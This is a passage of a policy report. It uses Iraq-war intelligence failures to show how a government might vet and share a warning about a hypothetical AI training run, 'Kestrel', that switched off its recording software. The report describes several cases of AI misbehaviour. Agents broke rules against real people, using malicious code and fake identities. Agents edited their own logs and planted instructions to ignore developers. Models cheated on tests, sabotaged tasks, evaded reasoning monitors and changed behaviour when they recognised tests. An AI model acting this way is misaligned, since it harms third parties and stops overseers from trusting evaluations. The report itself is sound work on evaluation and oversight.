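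The Energy and State departments both dissented openly in the estimate, but other agencies outvoted them. Agencies with no special knowledge of centrifuges had an equal say, and the text presented the centrifuge theory as the view of most agencies. The Department of Energy weakened its objection by agreeing, on other and much thinner evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of its analysts conceded that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before a war. The CIA and the Department of Energy thus supported the same conclusion for incompatible reasons, since the CIA would not have reached it without the tubes and the Department of Energy thought the tubes were unrelated to a nuclear programme.

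Powell told the Security Council that experts disagreed about what the tubes were for. But he said that most American experts thought they were for centrifuges, and he mentioned the dissenters together with the Iraqis. A listener could not have known that the dissenters included the government's own nuclear specialists. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had been more cautious than the American majority, finding no definitive intelligence that the tubes were for a nuclear programme.

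### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports about a supposed sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. One of them described an agreement for 500 tons. Vice President Dick Cheney asked about the claim in February 2002. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) reports that WINPAC, the CIA's weapons intelligence center, answered that the claim came from a single source and lacked crucial detail.

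The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract and would have known if there had been one. He also recalled a 1999 meeting with an Iraqi delegation that he thought wanted to discuss uranium, though he let the subject drop. The CIA circulated these findings but never briefed Cheney on them. Tenet said this was because the trip had produced no solid answers, whereas Prados believes the agency was reluctant to contradict the vice president.

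In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the alleged deal. That month, State Department analysts told the other agencies that they doubted the documents were genuine. WINPAC took several months to obtain copies. Meanwhile, intelligence officials answered questions from the Pentagon and the National Security Council without mentioning the doubts.

The CIA had kept the uranium claim out of a presidential speech in October. In January, Bush made the claim in his State of the Union address and attributed it to the British government. That attribution allowed the White House to use a claim its own agencies had not confirmed. Powell left the claim out of his presentation a week later.

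The IAEA recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. They contained forged signatures and wrong job titles, and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and the CIA withdrew its original reports in April.

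Britain never withdrew its claim. Lord Butler's 2004 official review of British intelligence judged it well founded, because the government had other information about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999 and had not relied on the forgeries. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991.

### What the analysts got wrong and what leaders added

The Presidential Commission called the American assessments "a major intelligence failure" and blamed scarce information, untested assumptions and poor checking of sources. The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached similar conclusions in July 2004, which *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (Acronym Institute, 2004) reproduces. The senators criticised "group think" and a "layering effect", in which analysts based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty.

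Neither inquiry examined how political leaders had used the intelligence. The commission had no authority to do so, and the Senate committee left the question for a second phase, which it completed in June 2008. The committee's chairman summarised the results in a speech, *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (Rockefeller, 2008). Many official statements had matched the intelligence of the time, even though the intelligence was wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* gives the example of Bush's statement in September 2002 that Iraq possessed biological and chemical weapons.

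Other statements went beyond what the agencies believed. Leaders described a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda that the intelligence did not support. They spoke about weapons with more certainty than the agencies expressed and omitted dissenting views. Rockefeller added that the administration could declassify reports that helped its case, while anyone who disclosed the rest risked prosecution. The committee approved the findings ten to five, and its Republican minority disputed them.

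A procedural mistake also made the published American case sound more certain. The White House requested a public paper in May 2002, months before anyone asked for the secret estimate that the paper later appeared to summarise. The two texts were drafted separately, and when officials tried to reconcile them, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the main judgements. Prados compared a July draft of the public paper with the October version and found that every change strengthened the accusations.

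The British inquiries found a similar gap between the intelligence and its presentation. Butler concluded that the dossier's judgements had gone to the outer limits of the intelligence, though not beyond them, and that its wording suggested firmer evidence than existed. He thought the dossier should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining which weapons it referred to. He found no deliberate distortion. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the war reported in 2016 that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". It also said that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established his claim beyond doubt.

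### The dispute over political pressure

The Presidential Commission and the Senate committee both found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The CIA's ombudsman agreed, although he thought no analysts in the agency's history had been under more pressure to produce so much for such senior readers. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) had judged that the pressure from policymakers appeared "unusually intense". John Rockefeller, then the Senate committee's vice-chairman, supported its first report but said members disagreed about the political pressure.

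The commission's conclusion did not reassure Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer. Few analysts would admit that politics had shaped their work, he said, and successful pressure is usually subtle. Cheney visited the CIA almost a dozen times and repeatedly sent briefers back for more. Prados argues that analysts censored themselves as a result. Iraq's foreign minister and several Iraqi scientists had told the CIA that the weapons did not exist, he notes, but the agencies gave more weight to exiles who said they did.

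The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied intelligence failures, doubted that political pressure explained the central error. Analysts had believed much the same under the previous president, and so had the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war. The CIA had also resisted pressure to endorse a close link between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Jervis argued that hidden weapons were the most plausible explanation for Saddam's behaviour, and that better analysis would have made analysts less certain but not necessarily right. He accepted that the political climate may have discouraged them from reconsidering.

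Jervis's argument is persuasive on where the belief came from, but pressure may still have protected it from challenge. The Department of Energy's reluctance to dissent before a war is one sign of this. Another came in late 2003, when a WINPAC analyst who had investigated in Iraq reported that Curveball was a fabricator. His office director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst said he was later asked to leave. A government that wants to know whether politics has affected its case should therefore find out what happened to the people who disagreed with the case, because those who agreed may not have noticed any pressure.

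### The inspectors' findings and the allies' decisions

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, so evidence was still arriving after the estimate and the dossier. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament. On 14 February he reported that his teams had found no such weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions, although Iraq had not accounted for many items. On 7 March he said inspectors had seen mobile food-testing laboratories but no evidence of banned activity in mobile facilities. He asked to be given months to finish the work. ElBaradei reported the same day that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

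These findings did not prove that Iraq had no weapons, but they should have lowered confidence in the specific claims about laboratories, tubes and uranium. CIA analysts had already shown how they might explain away such findings when they wrote, in a memorandum about the mobile laboratories, that years of fruitless searches by earlier inspectors were a sign of how well Iraq had hidden the laboratories.

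Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops to join the American invasion, and Spain and Italy gave political support. France, Germany, Russia and Canada refused to take part. Most of these four objected mainly to the war rather than to the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The French president, Jacques Chirac, said publicly in February 2003 that Iraq probably had such weapons, but his government wanted to give the inspectors more time. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had ruled out taking part during his 2002 election campaign, and his own intelligence service had supplied Curveball's story. Canada wanted authorisation from the Security Council. Vladimir Putin came closest to rejecting the claim, saying in October 2002 that Russia had seen no trustworthy evidence of the weapons.

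Governments opposed to the war also believed Iraq had the weapons, but their agreement was only partly independent. The Presidential Commission found that Western services had exchanged reports, and even analysis, without always revealing the sources. Several services could therefore mistake reports from the same informant for independent confirmation.

### Five checks for an AI dossier

The warning government could apply these lessons to Kestrel before contacting the ally. Someone who did not write the case should check it, to avoid repeating the CIA's mistake of letting Curveball's strongest supporter settle the argument about him. With six weeks of training left, two or three days of checking would be worthwhile.

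**Who had direct access to the model?** Nobody in the warning government has run Kestrel, and the government's intelligence service has only the test log and the engineers' messages. A dossier would repeat the Curveball error if it described the log as credible because a model of this kind could switch off its recording software, without establishing that Kestrel did so. The checker should read the log in its original form and language and compare it with evidence that the developer did not control. If the log places the test in the allied data centre on a day when the rented chips were down for maintenance, that discrepancy is comparable to the wall in the Curveball case and needs to be explained before the log is shared further.

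**Do the reports have the same origin?** The draft might cite "several sensitive sources" for the 3 trials in 40, when these could be the log, an engineer's message about the log, and a friendly service's report of a conversation with that engineer. All three would depend on one test and should count once. Each sentence in the dossier should have an entry showing who first observed the fact and how it reached the drafter. These entries would also let the government send a correction to every recipient if a source proved false. The DIA's warning about a fabricator failed partly because nobody had attached it to his original report.

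**What innocent explanation fits?** Kestrel may have stopped the recording software because an engineer told it to free some memory and that program was using the most. A fault in the test equipment could also produce the same log. The government should look for these explanations as seriously as it looks for dangerous ones, starting with the instructions Kestrel received. It can also run a similar test on domestic models. If three of them switch off the recorder in 2, 3 and 4 trials out of 40, Kestrel's result gives no reason to single it out. The behaviour might still deserve attention, but the warning would have to cover domestic developers too. Someone already convinced that Kestrel is dangerous may consider this comparison unnecessary, as the CIA did with the Italian rocket.

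**Who disagrees, and what do they know?** Suppose the intelligence service thinks that Kestrel deliberately avoids monitoring but has only modest abilities. The government's AI security institute thinks that the log shows a software fault, but that Kestrel will soon be capable of serious cyberattacks. Both might agree that "Kestrel is dangerous", although each rejects the other's reason. The dossier should set out what each body believes about the behaviour and about the capability, and identify which one has tested similar models. An ally could then question the institute's specialists directly. If the covering letter said only that "most agencies" agreed, the ally could not know that the dissenters were the people best qualified to read the log.

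**What would disprove the claim?** In an AI case, analysts will be most tempted to explain away a clean result by saying that the model knew it was being tested. Models do sometimes recognise a test, so forty clean trials would not prove that Kestrel was safe. But if analysts treat good behaviour as proof of concealment, no test can change their minds and they are repeating the reasoning about the tubes. If the government promises to withdraw its request after a clean retest, it should also write down beforehand what separate evidence of concealment would justify setting that result aside. It should apply the same rule to the developer's explanation, which may be true even if it is self-serving.

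The public version should be based on the finished assessment, and one person from the technical team should compare the two line by line, because a few rounds of drafting could easily turn "The model stopped the recording software in 3 of 40 trials, for reasons we do not know" into "Kestrel attacks its own safety systems". The same person should also listen to a rehearsal of the minister's speech. If an allied service supplied any of the material, that person should ask separately whether the service permits publication and whether it believes the report.

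These checks cannot guarantee the right answer. As Jervis argued, a careful analyst in 2002 might still have thought it likely that Iraq had some weapons. But the checks would have changed how confident analysts said they were. An ally that is honestly told "we have one log and cannot explain it" can decide whether that justifies a short pause that would disrupt little.

### Whether Iraq made later warnings harder to believe

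Rockefeller said in July 2004 that American credibility had suffered, and polling supported him. In a Pew Research Center survey a year after the invasion, large majorities in France and Germany said the war had reduced their confidence in the United States.

The clearest test of a warning after Iraq came in August 2013, following a chemical attack near Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, and David Cameron's government published that judgement. The House of Commons still rejected his motion preparing for military action, by 285 votes to 272. Cameron said during the debate that the Iraq episode had poisoned "the well of public opinion". UN inspectors confirmed the following month that the attackers had used the nerve agent sarin, but identifying the attackers was not part of the inspectors' task.

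That vote does not show how much of the opposition was due to the Iraq failure. Some members accepted that Syria's government was guilty but doubted that air strikes would help, or wanted to wait for the inspectors. Later warnings did not all fail, since many allies acted on Britain's evidence after the Salisbury poisoning. France and Germany also doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 partly because of their own reading of Putin's intentions. The evidence that the Iraq failure did lasting damage is therefore stronger for publics and parliaments than for intelligence services, which can examine more of the material themselves.

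Even a modest loss of trust could change the decision in a close case. If the ally, remembering Iraq, expected false alarms on 45 per cent of harmless runs instead of 30 per cent, the claim about Kestrel alone would fall just short of justifying the two-week pause.

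## What technical evidence can show about a training run

An ally that will not act on the warning government's word alone needs evidence about the training run. That evidence could be tests of a checkpoint, records of what the model did, computing and training logs, internal documents, staff testimony, or outside signs such as power use and chip deliveries. No single kind of evidence supports all five propositions about Kestrel: that the run exists, that the model has a dangerous capability or behaviour, that its safeguards are inadequate, that harm could cross borders, and that a suspension would work in time.

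### Testing a checkpoint

Testing a checkpoint is the most direct way to find out what Kestrel can do. Testers load the saved weights, give the model a task and some tools, and count how often it succeeds. Britain's AISI has models try to break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the results for The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

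Testing a second checkpoint can show whether a model is still improving, but ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, luck alone would produce an improvement at least this large about 18 per cent of the time. Kestrel's result of 3 trials in 40 is also imprecise, since it fits a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent. If 400 trials gave the same proportion, the range would shrink to about 5 to 10 per cent.

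Checkpoint tests support the claim about capability. They also help support the claim about harm across borders, since a model that can break into networks can do so abroad. They reveal little about how the developer monitors the model or protects its weights from theft.

Kestrel's capabilities, as well as its behaviour, need to be compared with those of other models. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). If Kestrel also solved Zero Energy, it would only be level with two models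 OpenAI has already released. The warning government would have to explain why Kestrel was more dangerous, perhaps because its developer had no protection against misuse. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects openly available models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, which limits what suspending one run could achieve.

Zero Energy also shows how a laboratory test can overstate a danger. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the simulated company had no security staff, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The Centre's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

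### How the test method changes the result

Honest testers can get very different scores from the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. The first set-up is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The second used OpenAI features that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Astra scored 96.7 per cent there even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so the set-up mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

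The lower score is useful for comparing models and the higher one for seeing what Astra can do with its maker's tools, but mixing them can mislead. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the first set-up. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that two settings tripled Sol's score. A government could mislead an ally in the same way, without inventing anything, by testing Kestrel with the best tools and its own companies' models with the worst.

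Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

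METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but this removed so much data on long tasks that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours, far more than METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

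How to score cheating depends on the question. A company that wants working software should count it as failure, but a government worried about a model that breaks rules might count successful cheating as a capability. Cheating would not set Kestrel apart, however. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an AISI study did so.

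The ally should ask for the test's instructions, tools, time limits, number of attempts and scoring rules, and then rerun the test. This would not rule out fraud, because someone with the weights could retrain a copy to misbehave, or the developer could hand over an older or safer checkpoint. Without a tamper-evident record linking the checkpoint to the training run, the ally would know only how that copy behaves.

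### Records of what a model did

Records can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models and two ranges. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions.

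AISI had created unusually permissive conditions. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to complete within its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

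By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. That rate is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI also could not say when the agent understood that its targets were real. Anthropic later reviewed the episode and, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), found Mythos 5 very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real developers. This makes it less likely that the model misbehaved only because it took the exercise for fiction.

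Such records can support the claims about behaviour, safeguards and harm across borders. They are most convincing when an outsider has matching evidence. In AISI's case, the software platform GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. But an outsider's evidence may not identify the model. The research group Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website but could not confidently link them to OpenAI, according to Associated Press.

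A model can also distort the record. The agent in AISI's exercise edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote summaries containing instructions to ignore developer messages. In separate AISI tests, some models continued sabotage that they had apparently already begun. Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its actions in 65 per cent of those cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Claude models. A record must include the model's reasoning as well as its actions to reveal such mismatches.

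People can forge a text log in minutes, and even a complete set of runs is hard to check if it is large. When Anthropic reviewed its own past tests, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then read. The review found four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic chose the search criteria and used its own model to read the transcripts.

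### When a model recognises a test

If the ally reruns the forty trials and Kestrel behaves well in all of them, the result is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside a test. Evaluation awareness makes this doubtful, because a model may notice that a tool's answers are inconsistent or that an obstacle looks contrived, and then change its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that more capable models are better at noticing these signs, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, published on 4 December 2026, reported the company's warning that it could therefore overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use.

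The effect on the Kestrel decision could be large. In the earlier retest calculation, a dangerous model misbehaved in 80 per cent of retests, and a clean result lowered the probability of danger from 5.8 to 1.3 per cent. If a dangerous model recognised the retest half the time and then behaved well throughout, it would misbehave in only 40 per cent of retests. A clean result would then lower the probability to 3.8 per cent, barely below the 4 per cent threshold for the two-week pause. If it recognised three retests in four, the probability after a clean result would be 5 per cent, and the ally should keep the chips off. A positive result would still raise the probability to 23 per cent in the first case and 13 per cent in the second.

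Nobody knows how often Kestrel recognises that it is being evaluated, and its own remarks may be a poor guide. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions.

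Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' results in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. This may be because some models misunderstood what was being tested, which was whether they respected warnings. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed this, but in only 22.8 per cent when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference.

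A small experiment on another company's model found the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on one task. The rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a statement that the environment measured agents' behaviour, though the author calls the work tentative. Together, the two studies suggest that Kestrel's 3 trials in 40 could understate or overstate the danger.

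Monitoring a model's reasoning may become less useful as well. Developers often use one AI system to check another's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. On 2 December, AISI warned that several properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The Straits Times reported on 30 November that AISI had told the British prime minister in a letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more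 capable systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

A perfect score on a safety test could mean that a model is safe or that it recognised the test. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. METR had said that it might worry more about a model with far fewer visible faults than Sol, because such a model might have learned to evade detection.

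Clean results are still somewhat useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models that scored better on its test also tended to behave better in real use, so the ally could use such a test to compare Kestrel with domestic models.

### Computing and training logs

A training log records how many chips are working, how much data the model has processed, when the developer saved checkpoints, and how far the model's prediction error, called loss, has fallen. The log and the data centre's customer records can together establish that the run exists. The log also shows how much training remains and which chips the run is using, which helps the ally judge whether a suspension would work in time.

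The ally can check whether the figures are physically plausible. Suppose each of Kestrel's 60,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. The fifteen-week run would then perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer's log showed only a tenth of that, either most of the chips were doing something else or the log was incomplete. The ally can also compare the log's entries for the rented chips with its own data centre's records.

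Some logs also contain evidence about behaviour. OpenAI tracks automatic warnings of misbehaviour during part of a model's training and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. A similar log for Kestrel might show when the model first switched off its recording software and what the engineers tried afterwards. A lack of warnings would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI accepts that its monitors may miss misbehaviour. Low loss does not show that a model is safe, because it means that the model predicts its training data well, which it can do whether or not it follows instructions.

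A developer could hide part of a run by splitting it between companies or labelling it as customer service. A forger could also put new dates on an old log. Forging a consistent set of records is harder when the electricity supplier, the data centre and the developer each keep their own. An honest log can also be incomplete. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI's models used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests and answers across separate training samples. A log designed only to measure training progress would probably not reveal this.

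### Internal documents and staff testimony

Emails, risk assessments and interviews with engineers can explain decisions that appear in a log only as a change of settings. They are often the best evidence about safeguards. They might show that managers knew about Kestrel's behaviour, that an attempted repair had failed, or that nobody below the chief executive could stop the run. If they revealed a plan to rent replacement chips, that would also help the ally judge whether a suspension would work.

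Staff may notice a problem before outsiders. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers raised safety concerns. But an employee's concern does not measure what the model can do, and the employee may know only one part of a large project.

An ally learns even less about a particular run from general alarm. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, found that the letter did not specifically justify its claims. The number of signatures would not help the ally decide whether Kestrel was more dangerous than other models. But the ally could check an engineer's statement that the recording software stopped in trial 17 on the week-eight checkpoint.

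Testimony and documents can be deliberately misleading. An engineer with shares in the developer might play down a fault, while a dismissed colleague might exaggerate it. A rival could forge a memo. If the developer knew that a foreign intelligence service was reading its messages, it might write some of them to mislead that service. The warning government should use unconfirmed accounts mainly to decide where to look.

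Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that began assessing OpenAI's models from within the company in November 2026, must follow a similar rule. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may examine checkpoints and training data and talk to staff, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

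Official reporting channels may also be too slow for an emergency. Fried and Sabin report that any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident and that the company aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days. But the ally has only five days to answer the request about Kestrel.

### Power use, buildings and chip deliveries

Outside signs are useful because a government can collect many of them without the developer's help. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, while sales and customs records show who bought chips. If each of the 36,000 chips at the developer's own site uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site should draw about 54 megawatts. If it actually drew only 10 megawatts, the warning government would have to explain how a run of that size could be under way there.

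These signs support the claim that the run exists and indicate its size and location, but like the electricity meter, they cannot show what the chips compute. Training often needs fairly steady power day and night, whereas demand for a chatbot falls when its users are asleep. However, a developer can fill the quiet hours with other work. A developer that expected surveillance could also run useless calculations at one site to draw attention away from another.

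Delivery records show who received the chips, but the buyer may have resold them or left them in storage. The records also wouldn't link Kestrel's developer to the chips it rents, because the data centre bought those. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without the other side's cooperation, and that the US government keep track of sales of American chips.

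### Forecasting from an unfinished run

Any claim about the finished model is a forecast, because six more weeks of training may improve its abilities and the engineers may remove the fault. The warning government can base that forecast on earlier checkpoints.

Suppose checkpoints from weeks 3, 6 and 9 of a training run completed a network-attack test in 1, 2 and 4 of 20 attempts. If the number of successes keeps doubling every three weeks, the finished model will succeed in 16 of 20 attempts in week 15. If the number instead rises by two every three weeks, as it did most recently, the finished model will succeed in 8. Twenty attempts per checkpoint are too few to determine which forecast is better. Even the week-9 checkpoint's true success rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent.

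Success at a long task is particularly hard to extrapolate. If a task has 32 steps and a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of completing each one, it will finish the task only 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that rises to 19 per cent, and at 98 per cent, to 52 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can often retry a failed step. But gradual improvement at each step can look like a sudden leap in the final result, so testers should count completed steps as well as finished attempts. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

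Trends across released models do not solve the problem. IFP cites data suggesting that time horizons for software engineering double about every seven months, which would mean growth of only about 15 per cent in six weeks. But the trend compares finished models from different dates, and a partly trained model could improve much faster. IFP also notes that Anthropic's tests suggested progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August.

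Forecasts are usually safer for loss, which tends to fall smoothly during training, and over short periods. Several well-tested checkpoints could support the statement "Kestrel will probably be better at attacking networks in two weeks", but not a precise date on which it will become dangerous. Analysts can test a forecasting method by hiding the latest checkpoint and predicting its result from the earlier ones. In the example, doubling predicts 4 successes in week 9 and a straight line predicts 3. The real result was 4, but the difference is too small to show that doubling is the better method.

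Behaviour is harder to forecast than capability, because developers try to change it. OpenAI's scores of 48 and 0 per cent show how much a result can differ between two models from the same company. If later checkpoints of Kestrel left the recording software alone, the trend in the scores could not show whether the engineers had fixed the fault or the model had become better at recognising the test.

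### Strength, speed and ease of sharing

With five days to answer, the ally could start with the electricity meter and the rental records, then examine records of the model's behaviour while its laboratory prepared a checkpoint test. It could use staff testimony to decide what to look for in both. The ranks below run from 1 (best) to 5 and are judgements for a case like Kestrel's, where the developer does not cooperate. Strength means how much the evidence can show about whether the model is dangerous, so even excellent evidence that the run exists ranks low.

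| Evidence | Claims it supports best | Strength | Speed | Ease of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Capability or behaviour | 1: anyone with the weights can repeat them | 4: days, once testers have the weights | 4: results are easy to send, but a retest needs the weights |
| Records of what the model did | Behaviour, safeguards, harm across borders | 2: strong if an outsider has matching evidence | 3: hours for one incident, days or more for all the runs | 3: the sender may have to remove hazardous details |
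| Internal documents and staff testimony | Safeguards, the developer's plans | 3: explain decisions, but depend on the witness | 5: quick to read, but checking the source can take weeks | 5: may expose the source |
| Computing and training logs | The run's existence, whether a suspension would work | 4: usually show little about danger | 2: about a day for the ally's own data centre, longer elsewhere | 2: mainly commercial secrets |
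| Outside signs | The run's existence, size and location | 5: cannot show what the chips compute | 1: hours or days if images and meter readings are available | 1: commercial images are easy to share |

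## Deciding what to share, and with whom

The most persuasive evidence about Kestrel is also among the hardest to share, but the warning government can choose how much detail to give each recipient.

### Five levels of disclosure

| Level | What the ally receives | What the ally gains | What the sharer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conclusion only | "The developer may lose control of Kestrel" | A reason to check its own data centre | A hint that a source exists |
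| 2. Reasoned summary | The argument, the 3 trials in 40, the doubts and the dissent | The chance to find and question the weakest step | Details that only a few people knew |
| 3. Selected data | The log of some trials | A look at the instructions Kestrel received | The source, some trade secrets, and a charge of cherry-picking |
| 4. Full data | All forty trials, the messages and any other tests | A way to spot what a selection would hide | The source, many trade secrets, and possibly a recipe for misuse |
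| 5. Access to the model | The checkpoint, or a supervised way to use it | Its own test results | Stolen weights |

The risk to a source depends on who else knew the facts. If nine people at the developer have seen the result of 3 in 40, a one-page summary that includes it gives the developer's security staff nine people to question. A developer that already suspects a leak might give each engineer a slightly different copy of the log. Even a short extract could then show whose copy had reached a foreign government.

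The evidence needs a separate edit to prevent misuse. If Kestrel broke into a network during one trial, a reader could copy the commands from the log, even with every name removed. Trade secrets are a third problem when the ally has its own AI companies, which might learn from the full data how a competitor trains its models.

Access to the model is the most useful level of sharing for the ally, but the warning government may be unable to offer it because its intelligence service obtained a test log, not the weights. If it did have the weights, sending a copy would give thieves a second place to steal them from. The ally's specialists could instead examine the model on the warning government's premises, which is one of several ways to check a claim without taking the model away.

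### Weighing a source against a better case

Sharing more detail is worthwhile if it makes the ally enough more likely to act to outweigh the risk to the source. Suppose the warning government would also lose $100 billion if the developer lost control of Kestrel. If the probability of danger is 5.8 per cent, a two-week pause that halves the risk saves that government $2.9 billion on average. If showing part of the log raises the chance that the ally agrees from 40 to 60 per cent, the disclosure is worth 20 per cent of that saving, or $580 million. If the disclosure also raises the chance of losing the source by 10 percentage points, it is still worthwhile as long as the source is worth less than $5.8 billion.

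The calculation shows that refusing to share has a downside, although no official can value a source so exactly. It leaves out what might happen to an engineer caught helping a foreign service. The intelligence service would bear most of the loss if the source disappeared, while the whole country would benefit from a successful warning. The service is therefore likely to be too cautious if it decides alone. Someone responsible for both outcomes, such as the head of government, should make the decision.

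The number of readers matters as much as the classification level. If each reader independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with ten readers and 63 per cent with two hundred. Britain faced similar choices when it shared intelligence about the Salisbury poisoning in 2018.

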